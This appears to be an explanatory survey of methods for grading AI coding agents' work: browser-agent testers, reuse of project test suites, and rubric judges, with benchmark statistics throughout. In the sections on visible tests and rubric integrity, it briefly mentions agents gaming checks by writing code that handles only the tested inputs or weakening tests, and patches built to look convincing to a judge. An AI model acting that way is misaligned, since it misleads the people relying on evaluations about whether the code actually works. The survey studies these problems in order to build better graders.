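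Scripts can also be too strict about results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examines this in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer. People checked every run that the scripts had passed and found no false accepts. One annotator identified 37 false rejects and another identified 35, with 34 in common.

In one of those tasks, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The script rejected the agent's answer, "Mount Huashan.jpg", although it accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others. These are desktop tasks, not patches, so the balance of errors may differ for coding agents. The expense tracker's first test shows that a browser script can also easily accept a wrong patch.

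### Language models that operate the browser

Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent driven by a language model over Playwright scripts because the agent can look for a Save button wherever it appears on the page and whatever its class name is. The tests can be instructions in ordinary language, and the same instructions work for applications with very different designs.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 101 requests to build a website. GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two doctoral students revised them into a final set of 647. Each test pairs an action with its expected result. An agent called WebVoyager carries out the action, examines screenshots and answers yes, partial or no. If it reaches its interaction limit, it must answer based on what it has seen so far.

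In Vibe Code Bench, each test is a workflow, such as creating an account, publishing a post, commenting on it and signing out. The benchmark has 964 workflows for 100 applications, and the workflows average about ten steps each. A browser agent marks every step as a pass or a fail, and the workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps do.

This threshold tolerates small faults, but because all steps count equally, an application could fail the most important of ten steps, such as the payment in a shop, and still pass the workflow. Conversely, a working application fails the workflow if the browser agent runs out of time or returns no usable answer.

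EvoWeb is closer to a repository task because the agent has to change an existing application. It contains 32 applications with ten requests each, and every request after the first has five tests:

- Three check the new feature.
- One checks that the new feature works with an earlier one. In a few cases without such a connection, it checks a general rule of the application instead.
- One repeats a test from an earlier request.

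In one request, the user of a link-sharing site wants to pin favourites to the top. A test of the new feature checks that unpinning a link returns it to its old position. Another moves a link in the manager and checks that the preview, which the agent built earlier, shows the new order.

The coding models did worst on tests that combine features. Eight of them averaged 0.51 on these tests and 0.55 on tests of the new feature alone. A grader that checks only the requested feature would miss some of these failures. Nukrai and colleagues analysed the failures of four models and found that the weakest, Haiku 4.5, often built applications in which each page kept its own copy of the data. Data that the model added for one request then never reached the pages it added later.

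The repeated tests are similar to pass-to-pass tests. Of those that had passed earlier, 5.2% no longer passed. Some of these failures come from the browser agent's inconsistency, so a single failure doesn't prove that the latest patch broke anything.

The browser agent's abilities also limit what EvoWeb can test. After inspecting about 200 test runs by hand, Nukrai and colleagues excluded hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation. A Playwright script can perform all these actions, so it may be the better choice for testing a drag-and-drop bug.

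Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, point out a more general difficulty. When a browser agent reports that a feature doesn't work, the application may be broken, or the agent may have failed to find the right button. They try to reduce this confusion by separating exploration from scoring:

1. A tool adds counters to the application's code to record which statements run.
2. An agent explores the application without seeing the grading criteria. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the unused code and suggests what to try.
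3. A program combines the recorded pages and actions into a map of the application.
4. A judge searches this record and decides whether the application meets each criterion. It has to cite evidence for every decision.

With these suggestions, the median share of functions that ran during exploration rose only from 91.9% to 94.3%. The applications that remained below 70% typically had faults that blocked the agent, such as a first page that crashed. The counters are still useful because they show how much of an application the agent never reached.

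### How often do browser agents agree with people?

Tran and colleagues had three reviewers repeat the browser agent's work by hand on 18 applications, with two reviewers per application. This produced verdicts on 1,401 steps. The reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps they shared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally operates the browser in this benchmark, agreed with them on an average of 86.4% of steps. Two other models did nearly as well, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36.1%.

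Random pass or fail verdicts would agree about half the time, so GPT-5.2's errors were systematic. The same model tied for third among 16 models at building the applications. A model can therefore build software well and still be a poor browser tester, so anyone building a grader should compare a candidate model's verdicts with people's before trusting it.

Agreement of 86.4% on steps could also mean many wrong verdicts on workflows. Suppose the agent has an independent 13.6% chance of misjudging each step of a perfect ten-step workflow. The workflow passes only if the agent makes at most one mistake, which has a probability of about 60%. The real figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to occur together and the human reviewers also make some. But we can't tell how reliable the final verdicts are from the agreement on steps alone.

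Average scores were fairly stable across repeated evaluations. When the same browser agent tested the 18 applications five times, the standard errors of the average scores were between 1 and 3 percentage points, and most differences between models were much larger. For grading a single patch, however, it matters more that the individual verdict is stable, and individual verdicts can change even when the average stays steady.

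Other benchmarks report similar agreement, but they measure it differently. Nukrai and colleagues cite 86% to 94% agreement between WebGen-Bench and human annotators. Liu and colleagues found that WebCraftBench gave the higher score to the application people preferred in 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%), and that agreement was 73.8% when the two scores were very close. A preference between two applications also reflects their appearance, so these results don't show how often a verdict on one function is correct.

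Changing the judge affects absolute scores more than rankings. When Liu and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another company, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, but 130 of 136 pairs of models kept their order. Changing the judge therefore matters less for a leaderboard than for a rule that accepts every patch above a fixed score, since the same threshold would be stricter with some judges than with others.

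In Vibe Code Bench, the more accurate models also cost more to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with people about as often as Sonnet 4.5, cost $1.48 per workflow, while GPT-5.2 cost $0.093. At these prices, testing one model's applications on the benchmark's 473 test workflows would cost about $700 with Sonnet 4.6 and $44 with GPT-5.2.

Lu and colleagues estimated that running all 647 WebGen-Bench test cases by hand would take 10.8 hours and cost $378. At that rate, $1.48 pays for about two and a half minutes of a person's time. A browser agent can work at night and on many applications at once, but a good one isn't necessarily much cheaper than a person.

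### Changes that a browser test cannot observe

A browser test can detect a change only if the change affects the page during the steps the test performs. Refactoring is the clearest example of a change that browser tests can't detect, because it is meant to improve the code without changing what the application does. A browser test can show that the refactoring didn't break the behaviour the test covers, but an agent that changed nothing would also pass.

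Expensify instructs agents not to use Playwright for backend services (software that runs on a server), type checking or the app's native mobile versions. A server fault may eventually appear on a page, as the blank expense did, but a browser test can find it only by opening that page. Other faults leave no visible sign in an ordinary session. For example, a patch might write passwords to a log file, or work well for one user but fail when a thousand use it at once.

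Tran and colleagues note that an application can pass their tests without being secure, maintainable or well documented. They don't assess visual design either, although a browser agent could examine it in screenshots. Assessing code quality requires a grader that reads the patch, and a library without a user interface requires tests that call it directly.

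## Grading features and libraries with a project's own test suite

A library without a user interface often already has the tests that a grader needs. Its developers have added them over the years, and together they check far more than the tests from any one pull request. To turn this suite into a grader, someone removes a feature, or the library's entire implementation, and asks an agent to rebuild it:

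1. They choose a version of the project that passes all its tests, and set up an environment in which the tests run reliably.
2. They remove the code to be rebuilt. If the agent isn't supposed to see the tests for that code, they remove those too.
3. They write a specification of what the missing code must do.
4. They check that the reduced project fails the tests for the missing code and passes the others, and that restoring the original code makes every test pass.
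5. They give the agent the specification and the reduced project, prevent it from downloading the published source, and run the tests on its patch.

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with 54 Python libraries. It empties the body of every public function, intended for the library's users, and deletes the private functions, intended only for the library's own use. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes single features. Its tasks in existing repositories average 790 lines of missing code, compared with 33 lines in a SWE-bench fix.

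*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an empty folder and one document, from which it has to write an installable Python library. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working program, such as the database SQLite, and its user documentation. The agent can run the program but can't read its code, and it may write the replacement in any programming language. *ProgramBench* uses newly generated tests instead of the project's own suite, so it shows what a grader gains and loses by reusing existing tests.

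| Benchmark | Size | Tests | Best results at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (December 2024) | 54 libraries | The project's own, open to the agent | 15.25% of tests passed |
| NL2Repo-Bench (December 2025) | 104 libraries | The project's own, hidden | 40.2% of tests passed on average |
| FeatureBench (February 2026) | 200 tasks from 24 projects | The project's own, hidden | 12.5% of tasks fully solved |
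| ProgramBench (May 2026) | 200 programs | Generated, hidden | No program fully rebuilt; 3.0% passed at least 95% of their tests |

The results come from models that were current when each benchmark appeared, and newer models would probably do better.

Other benchmarks take features from a project's history instead of removing them from finished code. *FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects pull requests that added features to 83 repositories and pairs each with its unit test files. *Doc2Feat-Bench* (2025), originally named NoCode-bench, has 634 feature additions found through release notes, and the agent's request is the developers' change to the documentation. On the Verified set of NoCode-bench, *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) reports a success rate of 39.47% for its method, RAIM. These tasks reproduce real development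 work, but tests written for one change can be too narrow, as they often are in SWE-bench.

### Finding the tests for the removed code

If the agent has to rebuild a whole library, every test in the suite counts. For a single feature, someone has to work out which tests belong to it and which code the feature shares with the rest of the project.

Suppose a project has a backup feature with two main functions, `create_backup` and `restore_backup`. `restore_backup` uses `read_archive`, which nothing else uses, and `format_size`, which the disk report also uses. Removing all four functions would break the disk report.

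Zhou and colleagues separate the two kinds of code by recording what the tests run:

1. They choose a test file, usually one per task, as the source of the fail-to-pass tests.
2. A language model reads the file and decides which of the imported functions it is testing and which only help with the testing.
3. They choose up to five other test files at random as pass-to-pass tests. These must not test the same functions.
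4. Python's tracing tool records which functions call one another while the tests run.
5. A program follows the calls from the tested functions. It removes the functions that ran only for the fail-to-pass tests and keeps those that the pass-to-pass tests also used.

In the backup example, this removes the first three functions and keeps `format_size` if the tests for the disk report are among the five files. Otherwise the program could also remove `format_size`, and the checks on the reduced project might not reveal the damage.

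The language model also makes mistakes in the second step. Experts labelled 605 imports from 30 tasks and classed 158 as tested objects. The published error rates imply that the model found 141 of these and wrongly included 33 others. When it misses one, part of the feature may stay in the project, which leaves the agent less to rebuild.

### How much of the interface to disclose

Unit tests can fail working code over a function's name, as with pylint. The four benchmarks disclose different amounts of the interface:

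- In Commit0, the public functions keep their names and parameters, and the agent fills in the bodies.
- In FeatureBench, the definitions are gone, but the task description gives each required function's name, location, inputs and outputs.
- In NL2Repo-Bench, the document describes the library's functions and lists its files.
- In ProgramBench, the agent learns only the commands and options that a user would know.

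The instructions to annotators for NL2Repo-Bench require a complete file layout and the signature (name and parameters) of every function, although Ding and colleagues describe their benchmark as having no scaffolding or signatures. *Repo0* (2026), which presents a method for generating repositories, accordingly groups NL2Repo-Bench with Commit0 as a benchmark that provides much of the structure in advance.

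As in SWE-bench Pro, disclosure also leaves the agent with less of the design to work out. FeatureBench's descriptions of tasks in existing repositories average 4,818 words, compared with 195 in SWE-bench.

Zhou and colleagues removed the interface descriptions from 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 10.0% to 3.3%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 16.7%. These drops amount to two tasks and one task, so they could be chance, though the researchers call them a marked decline. GPT-5.1-Codex's five remaining successes are more surprising. It may have worked out the names from the surrounding code or remembered them from training.

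### Letting the agent see or run the tests

Zhao and colleagues let the agent read the tests and run them without limit. This resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write tests first and then code until the tests pass. The other three benchmarks hide the tests used for grading, although in FeatureBench the agent can see the project's other tests when it works in an existing repository.

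Two experiments show how much this choice affects scores:

| Benchmark and model | Measure | Tests hidden | Tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureBench, Gemini 3 Pro | Tasks fully solved, out of 30 | 3 | 18 |
| FeatureBench, GPT-5.1-Codex | Tasks fully solved, out of 30 | 6 | 19 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Libraries fully passed, out of 104 | 3 | 18 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average share of tests passed | 40.2% | 59.4% |

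The gains could have several causes. Tests may contain details that the specification lacks, such as an attribute's name or the exact form of a result. Running them also helps the agent find ordinary mistakes. But the agent can also write code that handles only the tested inputs, like the patch that recognised a single string in `kernS`. Neither study reports how the patches did on tests the agent hadn't seen, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would benefit a user.

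Adding the test files to the model's instructions lowered the score of an early agent that Zhao and colleagues built. But when the agent ran the tests and used the error messages to revise its code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the 16 smaller libraries rose from 18.8% to 29.3%.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent run the tests for the rest of the project, as a developer would, but hide the tests for the missing feature. If the specification isn't detailed enough for that, the grader can show the agent some of the feature's tests and score the patch on the others.

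### Full success or the fraction of tests passed

Suppose the backup feature has 200 tests. 150 check which files go into a backup, 40 check the list of existing backups, and 10 check restoring. An agent's patch creates and lists backups correctly, but its `restore_backup` can't read the archives. The patch passes 190 tests, or 95%, but the feature is useless because users can't recover lost files.

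Another patch might restore everything except the original wording of the error messages, and fail ten tests as a result. It also scores 95%, although most users wouldn't notice the fault. The percentage depends on how many tests the developers wrote for each behaviour, and they had no reason to make those numbers reflect what matters to users.

Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works. Their main score therefore requires every test to pass. They also report how many programs pass at least 95% of their tests, which the broken backup feature would do.

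FeatureBench has a similar real case. On `packaging`, a Python library of packaging utilities, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 93.5% of the tests but did not fully solve any task. The tasks average 294 tests each, so about 19 per task failed. The score doesn't show whether one broken function or many small faults caused those failures.

Requiring a program to pass every test makes false rejects more likely, as it does with flaky browser tests. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. If each of 770 tests had an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, that program would pass them all only 46% of the time.

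The two measures can also rank agents differently. In FeatureBench, the OpenHands agent with Claude Opus 4.5 passed the largest share of tests, 45.5%, and fully solved 10.5% of the tasks. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.1-Codex passed 41.7% of tests but solved 12.5% of the tasks. In NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 40.2%, and fully passed three libraries, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.0% and fully passed five. The differences in full successes are small enough to be chance, but because the ranking can depend on the measure, an evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results.

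A pass rate also depends on how the evaluator calculates it. Zhao and colleagues list how many tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in each of Commit0's 16 smaller libraries. The average of the 16 pass rates is about 26%. Across all 16 libraries combined, however, the model passed 1,138 of 10,398 tests, or 11%. More than half of these tests belong to one library, Babel, where it passed none.

The starting score may not be zero either. Zhou and colleagues write that the reduced project must fail all the fail-to-pass tests, but their appendix requires only that the pass rate be below a limit, which a sample configuration sets at 30%. If a task used this setting, an agent could score almost 30% by submitting nothing. Anyone who reports the fraction of tests passed should therefore run the tests on an empty patch first.

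For a feature like backup, the grader can combine a pass/fail requirement with partial credit. The grader's author marks the tests that any usable version must pass, such as creating a backup and restoring a file from it. A patch that fails any of these gets no credit, and the grader scores the remaining patches by the fraction of the other tests they pass.

### Tests that use names missing from the specification

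Even a careful specification can omit something that the tests use. For example, the original backup code might keep an index of each archive and read it with a private function, `_read_index`. If a hidden test calls that function, it will reject a patch that restores files correctly without an index.

Commit0 shows how easily the preparation can cause this kind of problem. The program that empties the libraries treats a function as public if it has a docstring, a description inside the function. In `portalocker`, a file-locking library, the prepared module had no `lock` function, probably because the program classified it as private. But another file in the library still referred to `lock`.

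When Zhao and colleagues asked an agent to fill in only the marked gaps in this module, it changed nothing, and every test failed because the library wouldn't load. When they asked it to complete the whole module, it guessed that the library needed functions for locking and unlocking, and wrote them. An agent can usually discover a missing name from Commit0's visible tests, but it would have to guess the name if the tests were hidden.

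Ding and colleagues try to prevent such gaps before anyone uses a task. A program lists every class and function in the original code, and annotators describe each one. Python experts check the descriptions against the code. Coding agents then attempt the task, and a senior engineer examines each failed test to see whether the agent, the document or the environment caused the failure.

Some agents still failed because their signatures or attributes didn't match what the tests expected. Ding and colleagues attribute this to agents missing subtle constraints. Such a failure is fair if the document contained the constraint, but it is a false reject if the constraint appeared only in the tests. Ding and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind.

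They also changed the test run so that an error while loading one test file doesn't stop the others. An agent whose code is missing a single name then fails the tests in one file instead of losing its whole score, but it still can't achieve full success.

Zhou and colleagues had an engineer revise the automatically written specifications for 30 tasks to check their quality. Gemini 3 Pro solved three tasks with either version, while GPT-5.1-Codex solved five with the original specifications and six with the revised ones. This suggests that unclear specifications cause few of the failures, but the evidence is weak because the check covered only two models and 30 tasks.

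ProgramBench avoids the problem because its tests run the finished program and check only what it prints, the files it creates and its exit code. An agent can learn the expected result for any input by running the original program on it. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. This method needs a program that runs on its own, so it wouldn't work for a library that only other code can call.

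### Behaviour that the suite doesn't check

Developers usually test the common uses of a feature and reported bugs. The backup suite might restore a small folder several times but never test a damaged archive or a full disk. A patch that deletes the user's existing files when a restore fails would pass every test.

One way to look for such gaps is to measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Zhao and colleagues accept only libraries with more than 90% coverage, but many projects have much less. In 100 ProgramBench projects, the developers' tests covered an average of 56.8% of the lines, and the generated tests covered 79.7%. In the twelve projects whose own suites test the program as a whole, those suites averaged 66.1% and the generated tests averaged 62.2%, so a good existing suite can cover as much code as a generated one.

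Even when coverage is high, a test may run a line without checking its result, as Django's password test does. Yang and colleagues look for the worst cases by running their tests on a dummy program that is obviously wrong. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of the tests generated without a quality check. Using a tool that flags weak checks, such as checking only that the program exited normally, reduced this to 3.7%, and they deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. A grader that reuses a project's suite could do the same by replacing each removed function with one that returns nothing.

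The pass-to-pass tests can miss damage too. In FeatureBench, they come from at most five files, so a patch could break another part of a large project without failing any of them. Running the whole suite takes more time but would catch more of this damage.

Broader tests would still miss some faults. Yang and colleagues don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass every test and be too slow to use.

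### What reusing a suite costs

Using a project's own test suite mainly saves the time of writing tests. The only manual step in creating FeatureBench's tasks was writing installation commands, which took less than an hour for all 24 projects. Its tasks in existing repositories average 63 fail-to-pass tests each. If an engineer needed ten minutes to write each test, the tests for one task would take more than ten hours, and those for 200 tasks would take about a year of full-time work.

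Some of this saving disappears if people have to write the specification. The documents in NL2Repo-Bench average about 18,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and annotators must check every detail against the code. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this work by using existing documentation, but that limits them to well-documented libraries. They also exclude libraries whose tests take more than 30 minutes on one processor, because the agent and the grader may both run the tests many times.

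Language models have also made new tests cheaper. For each task, Yang and colleagues limited model fees to $3 for each of three steps: building the original program, generating the tests, and removing anything that reveals the code. Preparing all 200 tasks cost at most $1,800, not counting the researchers' time. A single attempt at a task by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 on average, about three times the $9 limit for creating the task. But like the generators that strengthen existing tests, this method needs a working original program to supply the correct answers.

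## Scoring a patch against a rubric with a language model

All the graders described so far run the patched code, so they need an environment in which the project works. Such an environment can be hard to provide for an old version of a company's internal software, which may depend on packages or servers that no longer exist. A rubric grader only reads the patch. One language model writes a list of criteria for the task, and another, the judge, decides whether the patch meets each of them.

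Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, introduced this method at Scale AI to pick the best of several patches for the same task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted it to compare coding agents. They work for Faros AI and have a commercial interest in the results. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a product that uses rubric scores to help companies choose a model for each kind of coding work. The researchers have published their rubrics, the judge's verdicts and a script that recomputes the results, so outsiders can check them.

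### Writing the criteria

Gerek and colleagues use this procedure:

1. A program copies the repository as it was just before the original fix and leaves out the version history, so that nobody can look up the fix there.
2. An agent reads the request, explores the repository and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion covers one property that a correct patch should have.
3. The agent gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have).
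4. The judge receives the request, the criteria and the patch as a diff, which lists the lines that the patch adds and removes. It can't open the repository or run anything, and it doesn't see the weights, which might influence its verdicts.
5. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

The first three steps happen once per task, and the last two happen for every patch. The criteria fall into four groups, or axes:

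- File change covers which files and functions the patch edits, and whether it leaves unrelated code alone.
- Specification alignment covers whether the patch does what the request asks.
- Integrity covers cheating and collateral damage, such as weakened tests, mass renaming or needless new dependencies.
- Runtime covers how the patched code would behave, as far as a reader can tell from the text.

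Exploring the repository helps a model write more specific criteria. For one task, a model that had seen only the request wrote that the patch should modify the file containing the logic for generating HTML. After searching the code, it could name the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. A judge can easily look for that name in a diff, but the specific criterion is riskier because it might fail a correct patch that solves the problem somewhere else.

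Gerek and colleagues therefore instruct the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. A criterion should not require a particular location or function name unless the request does. Before giving a criterion a weight of 3, the agent has to consider whether a patch that fails it could still be correct. Criteria about added tests or documentation get a weight of 1 at most.

The agent also receives a target for the number of criteria:

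N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

L is the number of lines the original fix added or removed. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 7 lines, which gives a target of 9 criteria. A 120-line fix would have a target of 18. The longest fix changed 232 lines, too few for the target to reach the limit of 60. The agent treats the target as approximate, and the 500 rubrics each contain between 8 and 24 criteria.

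The agent sees only the line count of the original fix, but the rule depends on that count, so it can't set a target number of criteria for a request that nobody has resolved. Letting the agent choose the number may work just as well. In a trial on 44 tasks from one project, the agent wrote an average of 12.3 criteria when it chose the number and 10.4 under the rule, and the scores separated passing from failing patches about equally well.

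### What a score of 0.8 means

Consider the expense tracker again, whose user complained that it saved expenses without an amount. Suppose the agent explores the code and finds two forms, one for new expenses and one for editing old ones. It writes five criteria, and the judge marks a patch against them:

| Criterion | Axis | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the user from saving a new expense without an amount | Specification alignment | 3 | Yes |
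| Still saves a new expense that has an amount | Runtime | 3 | Yes |
| Prevents the user from deleting the amount of an existing expense and saving it | Specification alignment | 2 | No |
| Changes only code that handles expenses | File change | 1 | Yes |
| Keeps the existing tests as strict as they were | Integrity | 1 | Yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria that the patch meets, divided by the total weight:

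S = sum(w × s) / sum(w)

In this formula, w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 if not. The patch scores (3 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 8/10 = 0.8.

If the judge is right, the patch is incomplete despite its score of 0.8, because a user can still create a blank expense by editing an old one. The score is therefore not the probability that the patch is correct. A patch that handled both forms but touched unrelated code and weakened a test would also score 0.8, although the application would do everything the user asked. A patch that failed only the first criterion would score 0.7 without fixing the reported bug. Some maintainer-written rubrics prevent this with blockers, which set the whole score to zero.

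The score also depends on the weights. If the agent had considered the editing form a must-have, the same patch would score 8/11, or 0.73. To turn scores into probabilities, someone would have to collect many patches that scored about 0.8 and count how many were correct.

Gerek and colleagues instead interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the task's requirements, weighted by importance. They count only requirements that a reader can check from the request and the diff. The estimate can be wrong if the rubric omits a requirement or includes an unnecessary one, or if the judge marks a criterion incorrectly.

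The original fixes averaged only 0.814 when the judge scored them against the rubrics for their own tasks. Only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. Some original fixes do have faults, but others probably lost points because criteria were unnecessary or the judge was wrong. The original fixes scored lowest on the file-change axis, where a criterion can easily require one particular way of making the change.

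### Choosing the best of 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, attempt every task in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each task, and GPT-5 marked the 16 patches. The researchers then selected the patch with the highest score and ran the benchmark's tests on it. They compared this with several other ways of choosing:

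| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B, tasks solved | Qwen3-Coder, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct judgement of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice, using the benchmark's tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

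The rubric did best with both models. It beat direct judgement by about 18 tasks with Qwen3-32B and 20 with Qwen3-Coder. It achieved more than half of the improvement that perfect choice would give over random choice.

Much of this advantage came from exploring the repository. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics from the request alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that is slightly worse than having a model judge each patch without a rubric.

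The comparison doesn't show that rubrics are better than tests in general, because the agent wrote its tests without seeing the original fix, whereas generators that strengthen existing tests can check their work against it. The rubric and the agent's tests also seem to catch different faults, since combining them gave better results than using either alone.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report an ROC-AUC of 0.886 for the patches from Qwen3-32B. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every passing patch scores higher than every failing one.

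### When the tests pass but the rubric score is low

Some patches passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7. Raghavendra and colleagues examined a subset of 100 tasks to check whether the rubric failures on these patches reflected real problems. They classed 54% of the failures as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were not useful, for example because the criterion required a particular solution, repeated an objection, or contradicted the request.

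GPT-5 assigned the labels and had also marked the patches, so it may have repeated its own errors. It had the original fix and the tests when labelling, which would have helped it identify needless requirements. But without people checking a sample, the 54% is only a rough indication.

One of the rubrics, for matplotlib-26291, contains both kinds of criteria. A user of the plotting library Matplotlib had reported a crash when saving a figure with an inset, a small plot inside a larger one. Qwen3-32B's patch avoids the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. The tests pass, but Matplotlib then ignores the inset when it crops the figure. The rubric usefully requires the inset to keep its position and size. It also requires the patch to set `self.figure` before a certain function call, although the request doesn't prescribe that solution.

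### Ranking patches and agents

Gerek and colleagues tested their scores on 7,291 patches that 15 coding agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per task, and GPT-5.4 marked each patch once.

They calculated the AUROC (also abbreviated ROC-AUC) separately for each task. Suppose a task has two passing patches that score 0.9 and 0.7, and two failing patches that score 0.8 and 0.4. Of the four pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the passing patch scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75.

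The average was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The scores ranked the patches perfectly on 109 tasks and did no better than chance on 35. The researchers had used some of the benchmark's tasks to refine the agent's instructions, but the average was slightly higher (0.838) on the tasks they hadn't used.

This 0.826 isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 0.886. That study pooled patches from all tasks, so it also compared passing patches for easy tasks with failing patches for hard ones. If patches for easy tasks tend to score higher, pooling raises the figure without making it easier to choose between two patches for the same task. The two studies also used different patches and models.

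Three of the axes were about equally informative on their own, with averages between 0.760 and 0.773. Integrity reached only 0.583, which makes sense because a patch can leave the tests and dependencies alone without fixing anything.

An average of 0.826 still allows many errors on individual patches. Patches that passed the tests had a mean score of 0.836, and those that failed had a mean of 0.513. Gerek and colleagues don't set a pass mark, but a grader that accepted every patch scoring at least 0.836 would accept 17.9% of the failing patches.

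The scores did better at ranking agents. The researchers averaged each agent's scores over its failing patches only, because tests give all of those the same verdict. This average ranked the agents in almost the same order as the share of tasks they had solved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means an identical order. When the average covered only the 42 tasks that every agent had failed, the correlation was still 0.914, so the result isn't just due to agents failing different tasks.

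Better agents probably also write better failing patches, which would make the score useful for comparing agents on a company's own code. But stronger models may also write patches that look more convincing to a judge, and the tests only partly rule this out. Failing patches that passed some of their fail-to-pass tests averaged 0.719, compared with 0.474 for those that passed none, so the scores reflect some real progress. However, 2,999 of the 3,606 failing patches passed none, and the tests can't show which of those were closer to a solution. Gerek and colleagues suggest having people rank failing patches to check the scores.

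The 15 agents also differed widely, solving between 25.2% and 79.2% of the tasks they attempted. Agents this far apart are easier to rank than similar ones.

The scores hardly separated the strongest agent's passing patches from its failing ones. Its passing patches scored only 0.062 higher on average, compared with 0.480 higher for the weakest agent. The strongest agent's gap may be small partly because faulty tests rejected some of its correct patches. Still, anyone who wants to grade individual patches from a current agent should first check how well the scores distinguish that agent's correct patches from its incorrect ones.

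### How much scores change between runs

A patch's score usually changes little when the model judges it again. Over five runs with the same rubric, the standard deviation of a patch's score averaged 0.020, and 4.8% of the individual verdicts changed.

Writing a new rubric changes the score more. When the agent wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. A patch that scores 0.80 on one rubric may therefore not be better than a patch that scores 0.75 on another. A comparison of agents should use the same rubrics for all of them and cover many tasks, so that one poor rubric has little influence. The average AUROC varied much less, from 0.818 to 0.842.

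Changing the judge's settings can also affect the scores. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, the average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 patches, and repeated runs agreed slightly less. The study doesn't establish which setting was more accurate.

### Disagreements with the tests

A rubric can recover correct patches that a strict test rejects. In django-16667, the date-widget task whose test requires `0-0-0`, 13 of the 15 agents extended the existing error handling, which returns the date as submitted. All 13 patches failed the test, but nine scored 1.0 on the rubric. The original fix scored 0.773 because two of the criteria required the existing return value. Like the test, the rubric imposed an unstated choice, but most agents happened to make the one it required.

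A rubric can also reveal damage that the tests miss. Django lets programmers define a default sort order for a table, and the task in django-14122 is to stop this default from affecting how a query groups its rows. One patch passed the tests but also stopped explicitly requested sort orders from affecting the grouping. A criterion covered this case, and the judge correctly marked it as failed.

The patch's total score of 0.083 is harder to justify. Two of the other criteria prescribed the original fix's way of solving the problem. The judge also failed the patch on three criteria that it arguably met. Someone reading the individual verdicts would find the real fault, but the score greatly exaggerates the evidence for it.

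The judge can also overlook an obvious mistake. A patch for astropy-8707 contains a stray line that prevents Python from loading the file, yet it scored 0.943 because none of the criteria covered whether the code was valid Python. A syntax check would have caught the error without a working environment, so a rubric grader should run that check before calling the judge. Catching faults that appear only when the program runs would still require some kind of test.

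In django-10914, the judge scored equivalent patches differently. The task was to change the default value of one setting, and four patches did only that. Three scored 0.762 and the fourth scored 0.238, because the judge gave opposite verdicts on four criteria. A team that relied on a single judgement could have rejected a patch with the same effect as three that it accepted.

The models may also have seen the original fixes during training, since the benchmark's tasks are public. Passing patches that resembled the original fix scored 0.872 on average, and those written differently scored 0.777. The scores still separated the differently written passing patches from failing ones, with an AUROC of 0.763, so they didn't depend only on resemblance to the original fix. Gerek and colleagues can't tell whether the agent remembered some fixes or arrived at similar ideas by reading the code.

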